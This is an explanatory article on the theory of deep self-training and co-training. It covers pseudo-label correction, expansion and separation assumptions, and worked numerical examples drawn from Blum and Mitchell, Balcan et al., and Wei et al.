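# Expansion and separation assumptions in the theory of deep self-training

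## Self-training and the student that beats its teacher

Self-training is a machine-learning method in which a model that has already learned something about a task guesses labels for many unlabeled examples, and another model then trains on those guesses as though they were correct. It is among the oldest methods in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) surveys its use on images, text, speech and genomic data. In *Generalizable Brain Tumor Segmentation with Self-Training and Tumor-Aware Deformations* (2026), guessed labels for unlabeled scans raised a model's average Dice score, which measures how well predicted tumor outlines overlap the true ones, from 81.2% to 81.9%. Language models that criticize and rewrite their own responses, and then train on the rewritten text, go through a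 similar loop, called self-revision here.

A student model trained on a teacher's guessed labels is often more accurate than the teacher. One line of theory attributes this to similarities between examples. If a mislabeled example has enough correctly labeled neighbors, a student that gives similar examples the same label can still classify it correctly.

### One round of self-training

In a classification task where every example x, such as a photograph or a film review, has one true label y(x), a round of self-training runs as follows.

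1. Researchers obtain a teacher. Usually they train a model on the few labeled examples they have, but a handwritten rule or a smaller model will also do.
2. The teacher assigns a label to each unlabeled example. This guess is the pseudo-label, ỹ(x).
3. A new model, the student f, trains to match the pseudo-labels, usually under some regularization, meaning an extra term or restriction that favors simple or stable answers.
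4. Researchers score the student against true labels that they kept out of its training.

Many versions of self-training repeat the round with the student as the next teacher. *How does unlabeled data improve generalization in self-training?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this repeated process. Other versions keep only the pseudo-labels in which the teacher has high confidence. Most of the theory covered here deals with a single round and fixed pseudo-labels.

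The teacher error, α, is the share of examples on which the pseudo-label ỹ(x) differs from the true label y(x). A model's mistake set is the set of examples it gets wrong. Training lowers the share of examples on which the student's prediction f(x) differs from the pseudo-label, but the goal is a low true error, the share on which f(x) differs from y(x). Pseudo-label correction occurs when the student's true error is lower than α.

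Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) measured this in an image experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image network that labeled 56.6% of its test photographs correctly, so α was about 43%. The student was a linear classifier on features from DINO, a stronger network trained without labels. After training on AlexNet's pseudo-labels for 40,000 photographs, the better of two such students labeled 64.2% of fresh photographs correctly. The same student reached 74.9% with true labels, so training on pseudo-labels closed about two fifths of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's accuracy with true labels. Results varied more with language models. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, strong students usually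 closed only about a tenth of it.

### Why copying is the default

It is odd that this works at all. Let a be the share of examples on which the student turns a wrong pseudo-label into the right answer, and b the share on which it turns a right one into a wrong answer. Then the student's true error is

α − a + b,

and the student improves on its teacher only if a is larger than b. Every example counted in a is also one on which the student failed to match its training label. To lower the error by five percentage points, then, the student must disobey at least five percent of the pseudo-labels, and they must mostly be the wrong ones, although nothing in the training data marks them as wrong. A student flexible enough to match every pseudo-label has a = b = 0. It achieves a perfect training score and an error of exactly α.

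Ordinary training leads toward this copying solution. A Stanford AI Lab blog post explains why for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Multiplying the teacher's scores by an ever larger number drives the loss on its pseudo-labels to zero without moving the boundary between the classes. Amini and colleagues make a related point about repeated rounds: if the teacher labels the whole unlabeled set at once, the next classifier performs just as the first did, so practical versions add pseudo-labels a portion at a time.

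Burns and colleagues tested what happens when the teacher's labels are trivial to copy. They added a sentence to each prompt giving the teacher's verdict on the answer, so a student could match its training label just by reading the prompt. Although the teacher's accuracy had not changed, students that had recovered around 20% of the distance to their ceiling on the original tasks now recovered 0.2% on average.

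Any improvement must therefore come from something other than the individual pseudo-labels. It can come from the data, if the way right and wrong pseudo-labels are distributed makes the wrong ones hard to fit. It can also come from the student's limits or from the training rule.

In a linear model with squared error, a student that can express only some directions of variation inherits the teacher's error along those directions and filters out the rest. The teacher's accuracy alone therefore does not determine the student's. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can express the direction in which the teachers err most.

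The training rule can let a student outperform its teacher even when the two are equally capable. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a teacher and a student that are the same kind of linear regression, both trained to full convergence without regularization. The student can do better provided the number of pseudo-labels is intermediate, because too few carry too little signal and too many reproduce the teacher's noise. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, find a similar trade-off over repeated rounds of self-training. Early rounds remove noise, but later rounds also erode the signal, so test error can fall and then rise.

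None of these linear results requires wrongly labeled examples to have correctly labeled neighbors. A student that beats its teacher is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that such neighbors explain the improvement. Supporting that explanation requires examining the data and the student's behavior on similar inputs.

### A teacher made of two words

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses a small example in which the task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative. The teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and gives no label if it contains neither word.

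Suppose the student is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and adds up one weight for each word in the review. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. That student matches every pseudo-label, including the wrong ones, and has no basis for classifying reviews with neither word. Regularization might spread weight over other words, but fitting the training labels doesn't require it.

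Now suppose the student is a linear classifier that takes sentence embeddings as input instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained network, here SentenceBERT, computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Consider a review that calls a film "an incredible waste of two hours", which the rule wrongly labels positive, and another that calls its film "a horrible waste of two hours", which the rule correctly labels negative. The two texts mean nearly the same thing, so their embeddings should be close together, and a linear classifier will have trouble separating them. To reproduce the rule's mistake on the first review, it would risk mislabeling many similar reviews, most of which have correct pseudo-labels.

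When Lang and colleagues trained such a student on film reviews, it could not match the rule exactly, and it corrected the rule's labels for negative reviews but not for positive ones. This is a fair illustration of the mechanism, but it does not show that the mechanism always works. The two students had different representations but the same teacher, with the same error rate.

### Why a teacher's errors are not noise

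There is a large literature on learning from wrong labels, and it might seem to cover this case already. Much of it assumes that chance produces the errors. Suppose there are two classes, and that an annotator flips each true label with probability ρ, below one half, regardless of the example. A student with true error e disagrees with a flipped label with probability ρ where it is right and 1 − ρ where it is wrong. Its overall rate of disagreement with the noisy labels is

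(1 − e)ρ + e(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

With ρ = 0.3, a perfect student disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a student that is wrong on 10% of examples disagrees with 34%. No student can get below 30% on fresh examples, because the flips are random. So the student that best matches the noisy labels is also the most accurate, a property that *Label Noise* (2024) calls immunity. A flexible model can still memorize the flips in a finite training set, but more data makes this harder and the errors average out.

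With a teacher's labels, the comparison is reversed, because the pseudo-label is a fixed function of the input. If the two-word rule mislabels a review, it gives that review the same wrong label every time. A perfect student disagrees with the pseudo-labels at rate α, whereas a copy of the teacher disagrees at rate zero, so the copy scores better in training, and more data only makes the difference clearer. The errors also come in groups. The rule mislabels nearly all reviews that say "an incredible waste", which gives a student a pattern to learn.

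For this reason Lang and colleagues reject the usual noise models. Models in which the flip rate depends on the class do not capture the fact that the teacher is either certainly right or certainly wrong on any one example. They also calculate that an earlier error bound, by Fu and colleagues (2020), comes to 4α(1 − α) on reviews that the two-word rule labels. If the rule errs 10% of the time, the bound is 36%, so the theorem allows a student far worse than its teacher and cannot explain one that is better.

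Noise models that let the flip rate vary from input to input describe self-training more closely, but they support only weak guarantees without further assumptions. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved that under such noise the worst-case error of any training method is at least proportional to the noise level. Correcting the noise therefore requires some extra structure in the problem.

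Experiments support the distinction between random and systematic errors. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports that classifiers withstand uniform label flips up to a tipping point, but lose accuracy at much lower noise levels when the flips depend on the input. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, found the same with BERT, a pretrained language model. Its accuracy on English news topics fell by only about 10% when 70% of the training labels were wrong at random. On Hausa news, where keyword rules had supplied the labels and about half were wrong, it fell by 35%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of error, because the English set had 108,000 training examples and the Hausa set about 2,000.

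A test by Burns and colleagues holds more things fixed. They trained linear classifiers on features that a GPT-4-family model had computed from science questions. Each teacher used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any teacher exactly, but it hardly improved on them. The researchers then changed only the arrangement of the errors, by replacing the teachers' labels with true labels flipped at random to give the same accuracy. This time the student rose well above the accuracy of its labels.

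### What earlier theory covered

Long before theorists could analyze deep networks, they had proved that self-training can help under narrow assumptions. Some assumed a mixture model, in which each class forms a cloud of points with a known, convenient shape, typically Gaussian. Frei and colleagues (2022), as summarized by Amini and colleagues, showed that for a linear classifier in such a model, on the order of d/ε² unlabeled examples bring the error within ε of the best possible, where d is the number of input variables. The teacher's error must start below a fixed rate. Most other results also concerned linear models. Zhang and colleagues analyzed a network with one hidden layer, still with Gaussian inputs, and proved that part of the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of unlabeled examples.

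Nonparametric cluster methods make weaker assumptions about shape. They assume that points in the same dense region share a label, and they recover the regions from the sample. However, the number of points they need grows exponentially with dimension. At a spacing of one tenth, covering the unit interval takes about ten points, a square takes about a hundred, and a cube in twenty dimensions takes about 10²⁰. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, so covering their space at this spacing would take far more points than any dataset contains.

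*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2020) assumes no particular shape for the data. The number of unlabeled examples required can grow polynomially with dimension instead of exponentially, provided a network can separate the classes by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues object that the analysis covers a single round of self-training and describes the best-scoring student without showing that training would find it.

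The theory gives each example x a neighborhood N(x), the set of examples close to it. Two examples might be close, for example, if allowed small changes can turn both into the same input. Expansion, with a factor c above 1, means that every small set of examples within a class has a neighborhood at least c times as probable as the set itself, so a small set of wrongly pseudo-labeled examples must have neighbors in the rest of its class. Separation, with failure rate μ, means that the allowed changes alter the true label of less than a fraction μ of examples. Consistency means that the student f gives the same label to an example and all its allowed variations, and R(f) is the fraction of examples for which it does not.

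Consistency is worth little without the other two and some fidelity to the pseudo-labels. A student that calls every review positive is perfectly consistent.

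## The origin of expansion in learning from two views

The expansion condition goes back to co-training, which is related to self-training but uses two classifiers that supply pseudo-labels for each other. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, devised co-training to sort web pages. Each page has two descriptions, or views: the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it from other pages. Either view should be enough to tell what kind of page it is. A page with the phrase "research interests" probably belongs to a professor, and so does a page that somebody else links to as "my advisor".

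Co-training starts with a few labeled pages and trains one classifier on each view. Each classifier then labels the unlabeled pages it is most confident about, and these pages join the training data. Both classifiers retrain, and the cycle repeats. For example, if others link to a page as "my advisor", the link classifier can label it as a professor's page even if it never mentions research interests, and the page classifier can learn new words that mark such pages.

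Blum and Mitchell tried this on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, of which 22% were course home pages. They began with 12 labeled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier added to the training set the one page it most confidently classified as a course page and the three it most confidently classified as something else. The two classifiers combined then misclassified 5.0% of test pages, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 labeled pages alone. The page classifier improved more, with its error falling from 12.9% to 6.2%. The link classifier, which had fewer words to use, improved only from 12.4% to 11.6%. These figures are averages over five random splits with 263 test pages each, so the drop in combined error is about 16 pages per split.

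### What independence buys

To prove that co-training works, Blum and Mitchell assumed that the two views are independent given the label. This means that among course pages, the words on a page carry no information about the words in the links to it, and the same holds among non-course pages.

Under this assumption, a teacher's systematic errors look random to the student. For example, a crude rule might call a page a course page if it contains the word "handouts". The rule always fails on the same pages, so a student that reads the page text could learn to copy its failures. A student that reads only the link text cannot, because among course pages the presence of "handouts" is independent of the link text. If the rule errs equally often in both classes, the link classifier that best matches its labels is also the most accurate, as it would be if the labels had been flipped at random. Blum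 and Mitchell proved that, with this assumption, any rule noticeably better than chance is enough to learn an accurate link classifier from unlabeled pages, provided the link classifier belongs to a family that a learner can fit despite random label noise.

Real pages are unlikely to meet the independence assumption. Even among course pages, a link that reads "compilers" is more likely to lead to a page about parsing than to one about robots. Blum and Mitchell noted that if independence held exactly, only one way of dividing the pages into two classes would let the two views always agree. Unlabeled data alone would then almost be enough to identify the classes, which is hard to believe.

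### A weaker condition

Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker requirement. In their setting a classifier either is confident that an example is positive or has no opinion. Let S₁ be the set of page texts on which the page classifier is confident, and S₂ the set of link texts on which the link classifier is confident. Counting only the positive examples, the distribution is ε-expanding if every such pair of sets satisfies

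Pr(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε · min[Pr(both are confident), Pr(neither is confident)].

Suppose both classifiers are confident on 10% of course pages and neither is confident on another 80%. With ε = 0.2, the condition requires exactly one of them to be confident on at least 2% of the pages. Exactly one is confident on the remaining 10%, which is well above that minimum.

Co-training makes progress only on examples where one classifier is confident and the other is not, because only those examples give either classifier new labels to learn from. If the two are confident on exactly the same examples, neither gets new labels, and the process can stall with most of the class unlabeled. Expansion rules this out until the classifiers have covered the whole class. It is a stronger assumption than co-training needs, since it applies to every pair of sets, including pairs that the process would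 never reach. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, later gave an exact condition for a version in which labels spread along links between similar examples and no link joins different classes. This version labels everything correctly if and only if, at every stage before the end, some example has a label in one view and none in the other.

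Independence is far stronger than expansion. Under independence, a link classifier that recognizes 99% of the pages in S₁ also recognizes 99% of all positive pages, even if S₁ is tiny, because the pages in S₁ have the same mix of link texts as the rest. Weak dependence, an intermediate assumption, has nearly the same effect. If restricting attention to S₁ at most halves the probability of any set of link texts, a classifier that misses 1% of S₁ misses at most 2% of the whole class. Either assumption makes a single round of co-training sufficient, so neither explains why the practical algorithm needs many. Under expansion alone, a confident set may grow only a little in each round.

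### Clusters with three links each

Balcan and colleagues illustrate this slower growth with clustered data. Page texts form n clusters, link texts form another n, and each cluster belongs entirely to one class. Each page cluster occurs with only three link clusters, whereas under independence a page text from a positive cluster could occur with link text from any positive cluster. Weak dependence fails too, because nearly all the positive link clusters have probability zero once the page cluster is known.

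Suppose the learner assumes that everything in a cluster has the same label. One labeled page then determines the label of its whole page cluster and of the three link clusters that occur with it. If each link cluster also occurs with three page clusters, one of these is the original and the other two may be new, so the total rises to as many as seven page clusters. These lead to as many as 15 link clusters, then 31 page clusters, and so on. The number roughly doubles at each step until the paths start to reach clusters that already have labels.

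Whether the labels reach the whole class depends on the pattern of links. If a hundred page clusters and a hundred link clusters occurred only with each other, a label inside this group would never spread beyond it. The two classifiers could then be confident on the entire group and on nothing outside it, and the probability that exactly one was confident would be zero. A graph without such isolated or nearly isolated groups is called an expander, which gives the condition its name. Graphs that link each node to three others at random are expanders with high probability.

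The two views can even be nearly identical. In a second example from the same paper, each view of a positive example is a list of d numbers, and the second list repeats the first except for one number, which is redrawn at random. This distribution still expands, with ε on the order of 1/d, so co-training works but takes more rounds as the lists get longer.

### How confidence grows

The main theorem of Balcan and colleagues concerns a process in which, each round, both learners receive as positive examples all the unlabeled examples on which at least one classifier is confident. Let s be the share of examples on which at least one classifier is confident at the start, and e the error that the user will accept at the end. If the positive class is ε-expanding, then with high probability co-training reaches error e within a number of rounds on the order of

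(1/ε) · (log(1/e) + 1/s).

The proof tracks the share of positive examples on which both classifiers are confident; call it p.

1. While p is no larger than the share on which neither is confident, expansion implies that exactly one is confident on at least εp. At least one is therefore confident on at least (1 + ε)p.
2. Both learners train on these examples, accurately enough that each misses at most a share ε/8 of them. Both of the new classifiers are therefore confident on at least a share 1 − ε/4 of them.
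3. The new value of p is at least (1 − ε/4)(1 + ε) times the old one, which is at least 1 + ε/2 times the old one.

With ε = 0.2, p grows by at least 10% a round, so it grows at least tenfold in 25 rounds. Once less than half of the class is unrecognized, the same reasoning applies to the unrecognized part, which halves in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε. This second phase produces the logarithm in the theorem. Since growth in the first phase also compounds, the argument would support replacing 1/s with log(1/s).

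The theorem relies on the strong assumption that neither classifier is ever wrong when it is confident. Balcan and colleagues ensure this by requiring learners that can work from positive examples alone and never label a negative example as positive. If the positive class is a rectangle, for example, the learner can return the smallest rectangle containing the positive examples seen so far, which always lies inside the true one. No such learner exists for most kinds of classifier.

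The 2004 theorem assumes a teacher that is never wrong, so it does not cover pseudo-label correction. Every label is correct from the start, and expansion carries these labels to unlabeled examples. The theorem allows closely related views, whereas the 1998 theorem requires independent views but allows a teacher that is often wrong. Self-training usually has neither independent views nor an error-free teacher, and Wei and colleagues later proved a theorem that requires neither.

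### When a confident classifier is wrong

Balcan and colleagues did consider what happens when the premise fails, though by a rough calculation instead of a proof. Suppose the two views point to different classes on a small share η of examples, so that labels can leak from the positive class into the negative one. Let cov be the share of positive examples that the classifiers confidently call positive, and opp the share of negative examples that they also, wrongly, call positive. If both classes expand at the same rate, the values after one more round, cov′ and opp′, are

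cov′ = cov + ε · cov(1 − cov) + η(opp′ − opp)

opp′ = opp + ε · opp(1 − opp) + η(cov′ − cov),

with neither allowed above 1. The middle term is growth within a class, which slows as the class fills up. The last term is leakage from the other class.

Take ε = 1, so that small shares roughly double each round, and η = 0.01. Start with 1% of the positives and none of the negatives. If the classes are equally common and everything without a confident label counts as negative, the recursion gives these values:

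| Round | Positives covered (cov) | Negatives wrongly covered (opp) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 14.9% | 0.3% | 57.3% |
| 6 | 47.5% | 1.7% | 72.9% |
| 8 | 92.4% | 7.2% | 92.6% |
| 9 | 99.5% | 13.9% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 25.9% | 87.1% |
| 12 | 100% | 69.8% | 65.1% |
| 14 | 100% | 99.2% | 50.4% |

The leak has little effect in the first several rounds. But a wrong label spreads among the negatives just as a correct one spreads among the positives, so opp also grows exponentially, some rounds behind. After the positives run out, wrong labels keep spreading among the negatives until the classifiers label everything positive.

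Accuracy rises as long as cov gains more in a round than opp does. The growth terms cov(1 − cov) and opp(1 − opp) are equal when cov + opp = 1, and beyond that point opp gains more. With balanced classes, the classifiers call half of all examples positive at this point, so someone who knew the class balance could tell when to stop without more labels. Peak accuracy depends on the noise. With the same ε and starting point, the recursion peaks at about 72% accuracy for η = 0.1 and about 99% for η = 0.001.

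Balcan and colleagues then simulated the process on random graphs with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view. Each cluster in one view had three links to clusters in the other, and each link went to the wrong class with probability η. At noise rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, coverage of the positives grew exponentially, accuracy on the negatives collapsed after a delay, and overall accuracy began to fall at roughly the predicted point. The graphs expanded equally in both classes, as the recursion assumes, so the simulation checks the calculation but provides little evidence about real data.

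Experiments on real text show a related pattern. *Limitations of co-training for natural language learning from large datasets* (Pierce and Cardie, 2001) used co-training to find simple noun phrases. Co-training closed 36% of the gap in error to classifiers trained on fully labeled data, but then the declining quality of the machine-made labels prevented further gains. Pierce and Cardie proposed having a person correct the labels along the way. Wang and Zhou point to a second reason co-training can stop improving. As the two classifiers label examples for each other, they become more alike, until each is in effect training on its own guesses.

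Some recent training methods for language models also try to keep their label sources different. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes pseudo-labels for each wording of a question from answers to another wording. *Co-RL* (2026) uses separately trained models and studies the benefit of drawing them from different model families, because views that are too similar tend to make the same mistakes.

Few datasets divide naturally into two views that are each sufficient, but the idea also applies to data with a single view. We can call two web pages neighbors if the links to them use the same words. A classifier that uses only the link words always gives neighbors the same label, so it is perfectly consistent. Lang and colleagues proved that if the two views are independent given the label, these neighborhoods give relative expansion with a factor of exactly 1, and their error bound reduces to Blum and Mitchell's.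 Their bound also holds for any other symmetric choice of neighbors, such as paraphrases of a text, as long as the data expand and the student is consistent enough.

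## What expansion and separation require of the data

Wei and colleagues define every condition in terms of small changes to a photograph. They use these changes because a photograph has no second view comparable to the links that point to a web page.

### Allowed changes and neighbors

Choose some transformations that should leave the label alone, such as cropping an image or shifting its colors, and a small distance r. The allowed variations of an example x form the set

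B(x) = all inputs within distance r of T(x), for some chosen transformation T.

Distance here is the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. With no transformations, B(x) is a ball of radius r around x.

Two examples are neighbors if they have a variation in common:

N(x) = all examples x′ for which B(x) and B(x′) overlap.

The neighborhood of a set V, written N(V), is the union of its members' neighborhoods. When each example's variations form a ball of radius r, neighbors lie at most 2r apart. With stronger transformations, neighbors can look quite different. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Chaos is a Ladder*, give the example of photographs of two cars that become nearly identical when cropped to a wheel.

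Because B(x) and B(x′) overlap, agreement can pass from one example to the next. Suppose a student gives x the same label as everything in B(x), and x′ the same label as everything in B(x′). Then x and x′ both have the label of the variation that B(x) and B(x′) share, so their labels are the same.

### Expansion

Let Pᵢ(V) be the share of class i that lies in a set V. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a has

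Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1}.

Sets of size up to a must grow by a factor of c. The minimum caps this requirement because no neighborhood can be larger than the whole class.

Suppose a class has twenty equally likely examples, evenly spaced around a ring. An allowed change moves an example by up to one and a half steps, so each example neighbors itself and the three on either side. If the teacher mislabels two adjacent examples, their neighborhood contains those two and three more on each side, for a total of eight, which is four times the size of the set. In general, k adjacent examples have a neighborhood of k + 6 examples until it covers the whole ring, and no other set of k examples has a smaller one.

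| Adjacent examples | Share of the class | Neighborhood | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 10% | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 15% | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 25% | 11 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 16 | 1.6 |

The ring therefore satisfies both (0.1, 4)-expansion and (0.5, 1.6)-expansion, so a value of c means little without its a. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) accordingly treats c as a nonincreasing function of set size. Expansion also depends on the number of dimensions. If a cube with sides of length l has a neighborhood with sides of length l + 1, the neighborhood's volume is ((l + 1)/l)ᵈ times the cube's in d dimensions. For l = 4, this factor is about 1.6 in two dimensions and 9.3 in ten.

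To show that a teacher's mistakes can be corrected, Wei and colleagues require c above 3, but only for sets no larger than the teacher's error rate in its worst class. That error rate must be below one third. On the ring, a teacher with two mistakes meets the requirement and a teacher with three just misses it.

Suppose the ring is cut into four islands of five adjacent examples, with no allowed change connecting one island to another. Each island is 25% of the class and its neighborhood is only itself, so the growth factor at that size drops from 2.2 to 1. If the teacher mislabels a whole island, the student can copy the mistake and still give all neighbors the same label. Sets smaller than an island still grow. Any two examples have a neighborhood of at least five, so the class keeps (0.1, 2.5)-expansion.

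Real classes may well have parts that are disconnected from each other. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, point out that the class of dogs may consist of separate breeds. They assume expansion only within each subpopulation, but then the teacher must give the right label more often than any other label in every subpopulation.

### Bottlenecks

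A class can also be in one piece and still expand very little. In a ring of 2,000 examples, again with three neighbors on either side, half of the ring has a neighborhood of 1,006, so c is only 1.006 for sets of that size. A student could label one half dogs and the other half cats while being inconsistent on just six examples, three at each of the two cuts, or 0.3% of the class. On the ring of twenty, the same two cuts would make it inconsistent on 30%.

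The Cheeger constant, a standard quantity in geometry and graph theory, measures how hard it is to cut a region in two. For a probability distribution, the size of a set A's boundary relative to its contents is the probability added by thickening A by a tiny distance ε, divided by ε times the probability of A. The Cheeger constant η is the smallest value of this ratio over all sets that hold at most half of the probability. A dumbbell-shaped distribution has a low Cheeger constant because a cut through the handle has little boundary and leaves a lot of probability on each side.

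Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2017), in *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, use a version that considers only sets inside a chosen region. With it they bound how long a noisy training algorithm takes to leave that region. Wei and colleagues draw on the same idea to bound expansion. If the neighborhood of a set is everything within distance s, then

c ≥ exp(ηs).

The growth compounds because each small step outward increases the set's current size by at least a fraction ηε. With η = 2 and s = 0.5, for example, c is at least 2.7. The argument works as long as the growing set stays within the sizes that η covers.

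### Consistency and separation

Expansion concerns the data alone. Consistency concerns the student, and its failure rate is

R(f) = the probability that some x′ in B(x) has f(x′) ≠ f(x).

This is a strict standard, since an example fails if even one of its millions of variations is bad. Neural networks often fail it, because tiny changes chosen by an adversary can flip their predictions. Lang and colleagues use a milder standard, average-case consistency, which measures how often the student gives an example and a randomly chosen neighbor different labels. If this happens 1% of the time, then at most 10% of examples can disagree with more than 10% of their neighbors, though every example may still have some neighbor with a different label.

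Separation applies the strict standard to the true labels y instead of the student's:

R(y) < μ.

Suppose the allowed changes in a handwritten digit recognition task included turning the image upside down. Sixes would become nines and nines sixes, so if all ten digits were equally common, μ would have to exceed 20%. A student that was perfectly consistent under these changes could not tell sixes from nines.

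Separation also limits how many neighbors can belong to different classes. If x and x′ are neighbors with different true labels, the label of their shared variation can match at most one of theirs, so at least one of the two points counts toward μ. With balls of radius r, classes must therefore lie more than 2r apart, with few exceptions. Checking the condition requires a true label for every variation, including blurred or cropped images that never occur in the data.

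### Gaussian classes

A gap of 2r can be much narrower than the classes. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with K classes in d dimensions, where K < d and each class is a Gaussian with variance 1/d in every direction. A typical example then lies at a distance of about 1 from its class mean. The only allowed changes to an example are shifts of up to r = 1/(2√d), so neighbors lie at most 2r = 1/√d apart, which is one standard deviation.

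These classes satisfy (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which sets grow least. Among all sets of probability p, the ones with the smallest neighborhoods are half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The boundary of a half-space of probability p sits Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the mean, and adding the neighbors moves it outward by one more. The neighborhood therefore has probability

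Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 1).

For p = 0.5 this is 0.84, a growth factor of 1.68. The factor is larger for smaller sets. For p = 0.1 the result is 0.39, a factor of 3.9.

Separation requires the means of any two classes to be at least some constant times √(log d)/√d apart. The failure rate μ then shrinks as an inverse power of d. Gaussian clouds overlap everywhere, so the true label here is defined as the most likely class. No method could work with much smaller distances, because the clouds nearly coincide when their means are much closer than 1/√d.

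In 1,000 dimensions, √(log d)/√d is about 0.08, while two examples of the same class are typically 1.4 apart. Examples of different classes are hardly any farther apart, so a method that groups examples by distance would fail. Expansion still holds because a large set is much easier to reach than a particular example. An example can enter a half-space by moving in only one direction, but to reach another example it has to match it in all 1,000 dimensions.

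### Curved classes

The same paper's second example allows for data that do not form round clouds, such as photographs. Each class has its own generator, which turns a list of d hidden numbers, drawn from a Gaussian, into a data point with many more dimensions. For a picture of a dog, the hidden numbers might stand for the dog's pose, its size and the lighting. The generators can bend and twist the space, provided they never stretch or shrink a distance by more than a factor of κ.

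With shifts of up to κ/(2√d), each class again satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. The proof reduces this case to the previous one. If two latent vectors are within 1/√d of each other, their images are within κ/√d, so the images are neighbors. Any set of images therefore expands at least as much as the corresponding set of latent vectors.

The allowed shifts stay small relative to the pictures as long as κ is well below the fourth root of d. With d = 10,000 hidden numbers, the fourth root is 10. A generator with κ = 3 would need shifts of only 0.015, while the typical size of the pictures is at least about a third.

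This example covers a much wider range of shapes than Gaussian clouds, but it still builds in the most important property, that each class is in one piece. This follows because a generator of this kind cannot split a class. The example does not ensure that different classes are kept apart, so separation remains an extra assumption.

### Neighbors that no sample contains

All of these conditions concern the population, meaning every example that could occur, weighted by its probability. They generally do not hold for the examples in a training set. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, this is because, when neighbors are defined as examples a short distance apart, the chance that two random examples are neighbors shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

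With the shifts used above, the chance that two random examples from the same Gaussian class are neighbors is 22% in two dimensions, about 7 in a million in ten dimensions, and about 2 in ten trillion in twenty. A million examples form about 500 billion pairs, so a training set of that size in twenty dimensions would most likely contain no neighbors, even though the population would still satisfy (0.5, 1.5)-expansion.

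A nearest-neighbor method would fail here because it needs actual neighbors in the sample. A neural network can avoid this problem because consistency training compares each example only with its own variations. If the network is consistent on the training set by a large enough margin, a generalization bound limits its failure rate R(f) on the population. In the version that Wei and colleagues use, R(f) is at most the share of training examples whose margin falls below a threshold t, plus a term that shrinks as t√n grows and increases with the size of the network's weights, plus a smaller remainder. Here n is the number of training examples. Once R(f) is small on the population, labels can spread through examples that are not in the sample.

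Expansion does not ensure that a network with moderate weights and a wide margin exists.

Stronger changes to images can make actual training examples neighbors of each other. Wang and colleagues (*Chaos is a Ladder*) define their graph on the training set and assume that the images of each class form a single connected piece. This assumption is plausible only with changes as drastic as cropping a car to its wheel. In their simplified model, the strength of change needed to connect a class falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of dimensions.

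### How large a neighborhood should be

Allowing stronger changes can only enlarge the sets B(x). Larger sets overlap more, which raises c, but they also contain more inputs with a different true label, which raises μ.

Two Gaussian classes with means six standard deviations apart illustrate the tradeoff. The table gives the growth factor for sets containing up to 16% of a class and the share of examples whose true label an allowed shift can change.

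| Largest shift r, in standard deviations | Growth factor | Share whose label can change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.14 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5.27 | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.11 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 6.24 | 15.9% |
| 3 | 6.25 | 50% |

The third row corresponds to the (0.16, 6)-expansion that Wei and colleagues obtain by tripling the original radius. Increasing the radius further quickly breaks separation and adds almost no expansion, because a set with 16% of the probability mass can grow by at most a factor of 6.25. If the classes were farther apart, the larger radius would harm separation less.

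Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, found a similar pattern in images. Contrastive learning trains a network, without labels, to represent two altered versions of the same image similarly and different images differently. They trained networks this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied how severely they cropped the images. They also linked pairs of test images when a pretrained network gave their crops similar representations. Finally, they measured how well a linear classifier could label images from the learned representations.

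- With crops that kept at least 99% of the image, most images had no links, and accuracy was 25%.
- With crops that kept anywhere from 8% to 100%, 96.4% of the links joined images of the same class, and accuracy was 75%.
- With crops that kept only 1% to 3%, 87.6% of the links joined different classes, and accuracy was 29%.

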